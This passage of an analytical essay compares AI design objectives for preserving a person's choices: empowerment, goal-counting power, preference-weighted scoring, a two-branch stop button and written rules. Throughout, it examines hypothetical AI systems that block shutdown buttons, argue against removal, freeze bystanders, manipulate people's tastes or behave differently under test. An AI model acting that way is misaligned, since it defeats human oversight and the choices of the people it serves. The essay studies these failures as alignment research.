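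We also have to decide how far back in time to imagine things being different. Imagine an AI that takes no requests. It always correctly predicts which book each reader would ask for, and delivers that book. If Ines had wanted the novel all along, the AI would have predicted this and delivered the novel. But if we change only her request this evening, and not her earlier tastes or the AI's prediction, she still gets the biography.

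The book she receives therefore depends on her tastes but not on anything she does tonight. A reader who only wants good books loses nothing with this AI, but one who would pay to choose for herself loses the chance to do so, even though the AI never goes against her wishes.

### Facts about the world or features of a model

All of this assumes that there are facts about what would have happened. *Decision theory*, a post about "could" and "would", quotes the philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of a piece of butter that was eaten yesterday and had never been heated. It seems true that the butter would have melted if it had been heated to 150°F. But the simplest "if" in logic makes a conditional true whenever its first half is false, so on that reading it is just as true that the butter would not have melted if heated to that temperature.

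Promises become empty in the same way for an AI that is certain what Ines will do. If she will definitely ask for A, then "if she asks for B, the AI will fetch it" and "if she asks for B, the AI will burn down the library" are both true. A rule using this kind of "if" would require nothing of the AI in Override.

In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Taylor considers a robot that knows its own source code. The robot takes action X and later confirms that its code always produces X in that situation. It still seems to the robot that it could have taken action Y. But a world in which the same code produces Y in that situation contradicts itself, like one in which 2 + 2 = 5. Soares and Fallenstein think that decision theory needs a way to reason about such impossible worlds. Taylor suggests two ways to avoid reasoning about them.

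One is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. On this view, the robot's options were open only in the sense that it did not yet know what it would do. A drawback, Taylor notes, is that something undetermined for one observer may already be settled for another with more computing power. In the library, Ines could regard both books as possible choices while the AI regards only one as possible. An AI that judged her options by its own knowledge would conclude that she had no choice for it to protect.

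Taylor prefers to say that if the robot had taken Y, its source code would have been different, and it would have seen different code when it looked, which removes the contradiction. A commenter on the post objects that a world in which a well-trained agent acts against everything it has learned might be very different from ours, and so a poor guide to decisions. Taylor replies that it is even stranger to imagine a perfect optimiser's code picking the worse option, and admits that the theory is not fully worked out.

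Pearl's models don't settle the dispute, because somebody has to decide what goes into them. *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* discusses a resistor that engineers can connect to two kinds of supply. They say that the voltage causes the current when they use one kind, and that the current causes the voltage when they use the other. This suggests that causes depend partly on how we describe things, but the kind of supply is a fact about the circuit that engineers can check.

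Another approach treats counterfactuals as tools that people construct because they are useful, but this already requires counterfactuals. To show that one way of constructing them is more useful than another, we have to imagine how people would do with each.

Chance also makes it difficult to make exact claims about unchosen options. In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek defends the title claim mainly on the grounds that nearly everything has some small chance of turning out differently. The AI in Early might have crashed on its way to the back room, so strictly speaking we can say only that Ines would very probably have got the novel. A high probability is enough for most purposes, but someone has to decide how high it must be.

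These disputes have little effect on the contrast between Early and Override. If someone requests the novel from both programs, one will supply it and the other will give a false reply, whichever view of counterfactuals a philosopher holds.

### Habit and other people's expectations

Some options are physically available but so unlikely to be taken that it seems odd to call them choices. Suppose Ines has borrowed a biography every Friday for ten years. Anyone who knows her would expect her to borrow another, and she would need a strong reason to ask for anything else. But if she did ask, she would get it. She may also be glad of a habit that saves her from deciding.

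A habit is more worrying if someone else created it. If the AI spent those ten years recommending only biographies, it may have done slowly what it did in one conversation in Persuaded.

Social pressure works differently, because it leaves an option available but attaches a penalty that other people control. Ines can still have the novel, for example, even if her family would stop speaking to her for reading it. An AI that would hand it over discreetly gives her a better option than one that would read the title aloud in front of her mother. Both would fetch the novel, so a test that checks only whether her request succeeds would give both the same result.

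### A mistaken picture of free will

Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that many of these notions (corrigibility is an AI's willingness to accept correction) depend on a false idea of how people work. When people watch a person or an animal, they can often predict what it will achieve but not its exact movements. They treat this unpredictability as something inside the creature, and its wants as having no earlier cause. They think of themselves and their own decisions in the same way.

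In that picture, manipulation is easy to define. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, the action came from Bob's will, not Ahmed's. But Ahmed's wants always have earlier causes, such as his biology, his upbringing and what people have told him. Byrnes argues that the better an AI understands these causes, the less sense it can make of the idea that some of Ahmed's decisions begin with him. He adds that people tend to call an influence "counsel" when they approve of it and "manipulation" when they don't.

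Byrnes also considers ways to repair the distinction. An AI could compare what a person wants with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, but even true information changes what people want. The AI could try not to care what the person ends up wanting, but Byrnes doubts that a teacher can explain something difficult without caring whether the pupil understands it. Ensuring that the person remains an effective agent isn't enough either, because someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips could still pursue them cleverly.

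This argument is a much bigger problem for Persuaded than for Locked, Override or Early. To tell Override from Early, we take Ines's request as given and ask what the AI would do next. The cause of the request doesn't matter, so we don't have to assume that her will has no causes. But in Persuaded, we have to decide whether the AI changed her mind in an acceptable way, and Byrnes doubts that any precise definition would settle that.

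Several commenters think Byrnes gives up too much. One says wanting needs no magic, since a system can be said to want something if it acts to reduce the gap between how things are and some target. Another describes deception without mentioning free will, as one agent giving another false or partial information that predictably leads the other to act in the first agent's interest. Byrnes agrees that such definitions can capture much of what people mean, but says he is looking for one that would also work for a very capable AI. The definition of deception would not cover an AI that used only true and complete statements about novels.

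Another commenter suggests that an AI could use the changes of mind people trust in advance as a guide to avoid changing them in ways they regard as illegitimate. Most people expect to agree with what they will think after learning more, but not with what they will think when drunk. Many would refuse heroin even though they know they would want more after taking it. Byrnes prefers "legitimate" to "not manipulative", but regards it as a label for a complicated mixture of wishes rather than a definition.

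Another comment describes a proposal from the research group ARC. Roughly, the AI acts only if the person's future selves would approve on the whole, including those who would have existed if the AI had acted differently. An Ines who had given up novels would be only one of many future selves, most of whom would never have had that conversation. According to the comment, the result depends on how much weight each future self receives, and choosing the weights is difficult.

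Nobody in this exchange offers an agreed test for whether last week's conversation about novels was advice or manipulation, and it is still unsettled which of Ines's possible wishes an AI should be ready to serve. Without answers, a rule against overriding people protects them less than it seems to, because an AI that is allowed to persuade people freely can get every reader to choose the biography without ever refusing a request.

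## Designs for AI systems that keep a person's choice open

Ines nearly always borrows the biography, so a library AI that predicts her choices well has little reason to keep the novel available. Researchers have proposed several objectives that would give the AI a reason to do so. Most reward it for what Ines could bring about, or for how it would have treated her if she had wanted something else. The alternative is to tell the AI in ordinary language to respect her decisions.

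### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), proposed a measure of control for any creature or machine that senses and acts, so that engineers would not have to design a new utility function for each case. Empowerment is

E = max I(A; S′)

where A is the action, S′ is the later state of the world, and I is their mutual information: the number of bits someone learns about S′ by finding out A. The maximum is over all the ways a person might divide her choices among her actions. If each action has a certain and distinct result, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results.

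Suppose a woman is in a room whose only door is locked. She will stay there whatever she does, so her empowerment is 0 bits. If she must instead leave through one of two open doors that lead to different rooms, it is 1 bit. Empowerment is lower when the options are unreliable. If each door sent her to the wrong room 10% of the time, her empowerment would be 0.53 bits.

Now suppose she has two options that she wants and 1,000 trivial ones, such as leaving a pencil at any of 1,000 spots on a desk. She has 1,002 possible results, so her empowerment is about 9.97 bits. Losing the two options she wants would reduce it by only 0.003 bits. An AI that maximised her empowerment could take both away and more than make up for the loss by finding three new spots for the pencil, because empowerment measures how much difference her actions make, whether or not she cares about the difference.

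The maximum is hard to compute, so recent work mostly uses "effective empowerment", which is the mutual information given how the person actually behaves. This measure undervalues the choices of anyone with settled tastes. If Ines picks the biography 98% of the time, her two books give her only 0.14 bits. If she always picks it, they give her 0 bits, the same as a locked back room would. An AI could raise her score from 0.14 bits to 1 bit by unsettling her tastes until she picked each book half the time.

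In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) describe two people locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key, and count the key holder as more empowered even if she never uses it. This holds for Klyubin and colleagues' maximum, but for effective empowerment only if the calculation includes some chance that she uses the key.

### From grid worlds to a coding assistant

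The first assistants of this kind worked in simple simulated worlds. In 2020, Du and colleagues estimated a person's empowerment from how much the person's final state would vary if they moved at random. In 2022, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained an agent to increase the number of choices open to another agent. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to the cooperative game *Overcooked*. None of these assistants had to work out what the person was trying to do.

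Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that help people write code. Their method cuts a finished program at a random point, and a language model estimates how likely the rest of the text is, word by word. The researchers keep the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold, and train the assistant to write that much and stop.

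If the next four words have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.5, the first three together have a probability of 0.90, and all four have 0.45. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer. Ellis and colleagues reason that a person typing predictable text has little influence on what happens next, so the assistant should get them quickly to the point where their decision matters.

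One small assistant trained this way helped another language model, playing the programmer, solve more than twice the share of 554 problems that it solved with the best alternative. Ellis and colleagues also had 18 people try the assistant alongside an untrained one that could suggest at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Fourteen preferred the trained assistant, even though people accepted slightly fewer suggestions from it, about 17 each compared with 21. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333, and they were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% from the untrained assistant.

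The result suggests that people like an assistant that leaves important decisions to them, at least on short competition-style problems. But the method treats a decision as important when it is hard to predict. A diner who orders soup 95% of the time is predictable enough for this assistant to order for her, even if she would pay to do it herself. This mattered less in the experiment because a programmer could always reject a suggestion and type something else.

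### Other people in the room

An assistant that gives its user more control can take control away from someone else. Yang and colleagues studied this in small grids containing a user, a bystander, an assistant and boxes that could block the way. They trained assistants either to raise the user's empowerment or to help with the user's inferred goal, then measured the bystander's empowerment. The table shows how often, in 100 layouts per row, the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that moved at random.

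| What the assistant could do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to help with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objective mattered a great deal for the stronger assistants but little for the weaker ones. Yang and colleagues think the 96% arose because an assistant pursuing the user's goal treated the bystander as interference, which it could remove by freezing them. An assistant using the empowerment objective had less to gain from freezing the bystander, because its calculation already assumed they would move at random.

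Some of these losses came from what the assistant failed to do. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because freeing the bystander would not help the user. This counts as a loss because the comparison is with a randomly moving assistant, which would sometimes shift the box. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander would have lost nothing.

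Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the ordinary version had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The sum weighted the two people equally, and Yang and colleagues know of no correct way to choose the weights.

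### Counting goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace mutual information with a count of the goals a person could reach. Their measure of one person's power is

power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

where the sum runs over her possible goals g, and C(g) is roughly the chance that she would reach g if she wanted it, with a discount for delay. Someone who can reliably reach any of k goals has log₂ k bits. Squaring favours reliable options. A choice between two certain results is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, is worth 0.

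This improves on effective empowerment because the calculation includes what Ines would do if she wanted the novel, however unlikely she is to want it. Her power is 1 bit if the AI would bring her either book, and 0 if it would pretend the novel was out on loan. The AI also has a reason to mention the novel if she doesn't know about it, since she can't ask for a book she has never heard of. But if the AI has talked her out of reading novels, her power is still 1 bit, because she would get the novel if she wanted it.

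Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tested an earlier version on a robot in a tiny grid. A locked door stood between a simulated human and a green square that she wanted to reach. The robot did not know which square she wanted. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The setup is close to Locke's room, and the robot opened the door without evidence that anyone wished to leave. The test was very small, with one person and one useful thing for the robot to do.

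The rest of Heitzig and Potham's case is mathematical. One result is that the best number of options to offer someone who makes mistakes is about e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably she picks what she wants. At a β of 3 that is about 19 options, so the robot would not offer her a thousand pencil positions. But it would rate 19 pencil positions as highly as 19 books, because every goal counts equally. Heitzig and Potham chose this so that the robot would not rely on guesses about what people want. They suggest that a later version could weight goals by how likely the person is to have them.

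The robot would also ask people to confirm orders. In one example, the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and waiting a step reduces the value of a goal by 1%. Obeying at once gives each goal a score of 0.89. Asking for one confirmation raises the score to 0.96, and asking for a second lowers it slightly. If she never made mistakes, the robot in this example would not ask at all because, like the household helper, it consults her only to avoid errors.

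Heitzig and Potham also try to protect people in the bystander's position. With their 2025 settings, each person adds a penalty of one divided by the number of goals she can reliably reach, and the robot tries to keep the total low. Taking away someone's last alternative raises her penalty from 1/2 to 1. Giving more options to one other person who starts with two can't make up for this, because that person's penalty is only 1/2 to begin with. But raising two such people from two options to eight each would be enough, because their penalties would fall by 3/4 in total. A stricter setting would protect her against a larger group, but under any fixed setting, gains to enough people would outweigh her loss.

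### Serving the preferences she might have had

Instead of counting options, engineers can score an AI on how well it would serve each preference a person might have. *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, a 2021 forum post, describes an AI that plans the food for a meetup. In each training run, the engineers pick a food at random and have simulated guests talk about wanting it. The AI earns reward if the guests get that food. It can find out which food to order only by listening, so it learns to respond to what people say. The score is

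score = Σ w(v) · v(what the AI does for someone who wants v)

where w(v) is the weight on preference v, and the function v(…) is how good the result is by that preference's own standard.

Suppose Ines wants one of two books, A or B. Getting the one she wants is worth 10 to her, getting the other is worth 0, and answering a question takes away 0.5. She wants A 98% of the time. If the weights on A and B match that frequency, always giving her A scores 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 and asking scores 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, so the AI should give her A without asking. If the weights are equal, always giving her A scores 5 and asking still scores 9.5, so the AI should ask, even though Ines still wants A 98% of the time. The AI should ask whenever B has a weight above 5%, so whoever sets the weights decides whether Ines is asked.

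An AI that set the weights from its own forecasts would behave like the household helper and ask less as it learned more about her. Engineers could require equal weights, but then they would have to decide what counts as one preference. "Biography" and "novel" get half each, but if the catalogue lists 99 novels separately, the biography gets 1%. Equal weights would also make people answer questions when they don't value choosing.

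Ines seems the right person to set the weight, since it depends on how much she values choosing. She could do this without thinking in percentages, by telling the AI whether to check with her about books. Engineers would need a default only until she did. The weight would then reflect how much she cares about the AI's readiness to serve her other possible wishes, rather than how likely she is to have them.

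The example also leaves out a third policy, often better than asking, in which the AI puts A on Ines's desk and swaps it for B if she objects. Suppose having to ask for a swap lowers the score by 1. With weights of 98% and 2%, this policy scores 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 9 = 9.98, better than either of the others. With equal weights it scores 9.5, the same as asking. When a decision is easy to reverse, a default she can actually refuse gives Ines nearly everything that asking would. This policy is much less attractive for surgery, or where people tend to accept whatever they are given.

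### A stop button with two branches

The meetup planner grew out of an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *Stop button*, which applies the same method to a single choice: whether an AI keeps running. The difficulty is that an AI with almost any task can do more of it by staying on, so it has a reason to block its stop button or talk people out of pressing it. The post proposes the utility function

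U = B_s + V_f

B is 1 if the button works and the AI shuts down, and V is how well the AI does its ordinary task. The small letters stand for two imagined branches, s in which someone tries to press the button and f in which nobody does. The AI gets credit for shutting down in s and for doing its task in f. If perfect task performance is also worth 1, three possible policies score as follows.

| What the AI does | B_s | V_f | U |
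|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button working and gets on with the task | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blocks the button | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Presses its own button at once | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The AI calculates each branch by fixing the variable in its world model for whether people want to press the button, much as Pearl's method fixes Ines's request. Since nothing the AI does can change a fixed variable, it gains nothing by frightening people into pressing the button or charming them out of it. A drawback noted in the post is that the threat of being stopped gives the AI no reason to please anyone either. If people want it to behave well while it is running, they have to build that into V.

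The post acknowledges other problems. The AI might watch people obsessively for signs that they want to stop it. It would also have no reason to make the button stop its other projects, so drones it had already launched could carry on after it shut down. The "someone" in "someone tries to press it" could mean anyone on Earth or only the people nearby.

A commenter called So8res objected to the central idea with a story about two days. On Monday the AI considers frightening people into wanting to stop it, but rejects the plan because their wish counts only if the AI didn't cause it. On Tuesday it is building something deadly, and people rush to the button in horror. By Monday's reasoning, the AI caused this wish too. So8res asked why it wouldn't lock the doors and ignore them.

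The reply relies on how engineers would train the AI. In each simulated run, the AI carries out its plans, including any that involve deadly machines or locked doors, and at some point the engineers make the simulated people want to stop it. A policy that has locked the doors by then loses the credit for shutting down, so training discourages locking them. The trained AI also has no special way to tell whether a wish was imposed, because it observes only people heading for the button. If they already want to press it, imposing that wish changes nothing, and branch s is what is actually happening.

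*Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* concedes that a different form of So8res's objection still applies. People's wishes never depend on what the AI does during training, but they do in real life, and a capable AI could notice. The proposer thinks this matters little for a stop button, because the AI shuts down soon after people turn against it and has little time to find out. The meetup planner has much more time to notice. If guests object to the food just after each of its suggestions, it may conclude that they are reacting to it. It could then no longer learn from what they say which food earns the reward, so it would have no reason to follow their wishes.

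More training of the same kind doesn't solve this. Suppose that in training, an objection follows a suggestion by coincidence one time in ten. Ten in a row would happen once in ten billion runs, so an AI that behaves badly in that case loses almost nothing in training. But ten real objections in a row are quite ordinary. The follow-up post considers several repairs and finds none that scales. Nobody in the exchange ran an experiment, so the two-branch score is best seen as a precise statement of what a stop button should do, without a reliable way to train an AI to do it.

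### Rules in plain language

Developers can also write down how a model should treat people's decisions and train it to comply. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains the reasons for the behavior it asks for and reserves firm rules for some high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, it generally puts safety first, meaning that the model should not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI. This priority protects people's power to correct the model, as a stop button does, but it alone does not protect Ines's power to choose her own book. An AI could accept every correction from its developers and still hide the novel.

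A rule for her case might tell the AI to fetch what she asks for, state any disagreement openly, and not try to influence her opinions behind her back. Written rules can draw on distinctions that are hard to put into a formula. A language model can recognize that a novel matters more to a reader than a pencil's position does, even if no one has listed her possible goals. But the developer has to trust the model's interpretation of phrases such as "behind her back", which Byrnes doubted anyone could define precisely.

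*Who's in Charge?* (2026) defines "situational disempowerment" so that researchers can look for it in real conversations with assistants. A central requirement is that people stay in line with their own values, which they have to discover for themselves. An assistant that substitutes its own judgment of what matters for the user's risks disempowering them, even if its intentions are good. For example, a user may come under unconscious pressure to decide that economic needs should override environmental protection, or the reverse. Under this definition, technology can change how people behave, and even weaken their skills, without disempowering them.

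This would help detect an AI that argued Ines out of reading novels, which none of the counts of options can do. It is less useful for finding an AI that would refuse her request, because a record of her getting the biography doesn't show that the AI would refuse. The researchers analyse only single conversations, for privacy reasons, so they could not see ten years of gentle recommendations.

Testers could look for hidden refusals by asking copies of the assistant for B, as an engineer could with the library AI. If 300 independent requests all succeed, the testers can be about 95% confident that the assistant refuses fewer than 1% of requests like those, provided it doesn't comply more often when it recognises a test.

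### Three demands on any design

A good design should count only the options a person cares about, give the AI no reason to manipulate her, and leave her free to give up an option or commit herself in advance, but none of the designs discussed here does all three.

| Design | Only options she cares about | No reason to manipulate | Free to give up an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | No | The maximum ignores her tastes; the effective version rewards unsettling them | No, her score falls |
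| Heitzig and Potham's power | Only if someone weights the goals | No, false beliefs can raise her score | Often not |
| Scoring across preferences | If the weights are right | Yes in training, doubtful once people react to the AI | Yes, if her possible wishes include this one |
| Two-branch stop button | Covers one option | As above | No, the AI gains by keeping the button |
| Written rules | If the model understands her | As far as the rule defines manipulation | Yes, if the rule allows it |

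Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a robot could raise people's measured power by giving them false beliefs. Suppose two neighbours would each cooperate if they expected the other to, but each correctly expects the other not to. A robot that convinced each that the other would cooperate would help them reach more of their goals, and so would raise their measured power. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing gaps between what people believe about each other and what the robot's own model predicts. This penalty would discourage that kind of lie, but it would not discourage a campaign against novels.

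The last demand is the hardest for designs that reward keeping options open. Heitzig and Potham show that their robot would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because an owner who pressed the button would lose the robot's help for good. It would usually allow a pause button, but not if it estimated that a pause was too likely or its help too valuable. They also expect it to give someone the means to harm herself only if it predicted that she probably wouldn't use them. The robot would therefore stop an owner who wants to live without it from doing so, in order to preserve her power. The stop-button AI has a milder version of the same fault, because if people came to trust it so much that they decided to destroy the button, it would have a reason to argue against their decision.

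Deterrence shows how badly this can go when a country can keep the peace only by making surrender impossible. If the country can still surrender, a challenger attacks, and the country can then either surrender or retaliate. That gives it two reachable results, or 1 bit. If it can't surrender, nobody attacks and peace is the only reachable result, or 0 bits. An AI that looked no further would protect the power to surrender and bring on the attack. Looking further ahead might correct this, because a country at peace can do many things that a defeated one can't, but the AI would have to predict the challenger's response well enough to see those later options.

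Scoring an AI across possible preferences can handle this case more directly if those preferences include wishes about options. A person might want surrender ruled out, and an AI that refused to help rule it out would fail to serve that preference. Someone who finds choosing tiring might want the AI to pick her dinner without asking, so asking her would count as a mismatch. One sentence in a set of written rules can also require the AI to respect such wishes.

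Both approaches need a policy for people who change their minds. After an attack, the country will want to surrender, just as Ines may ask at three in the morning for the whisky she told the AI to refuse her. An AI that always obeys the latest request makes commitment impossible, but one that never lets people withdraw a commitment can trap someone who made it at a bad moment. A waiting period would work for Ines, because her craving will probably pass by morning. It would work for the country only if the wait were longer than the challenger was prepared to fight.
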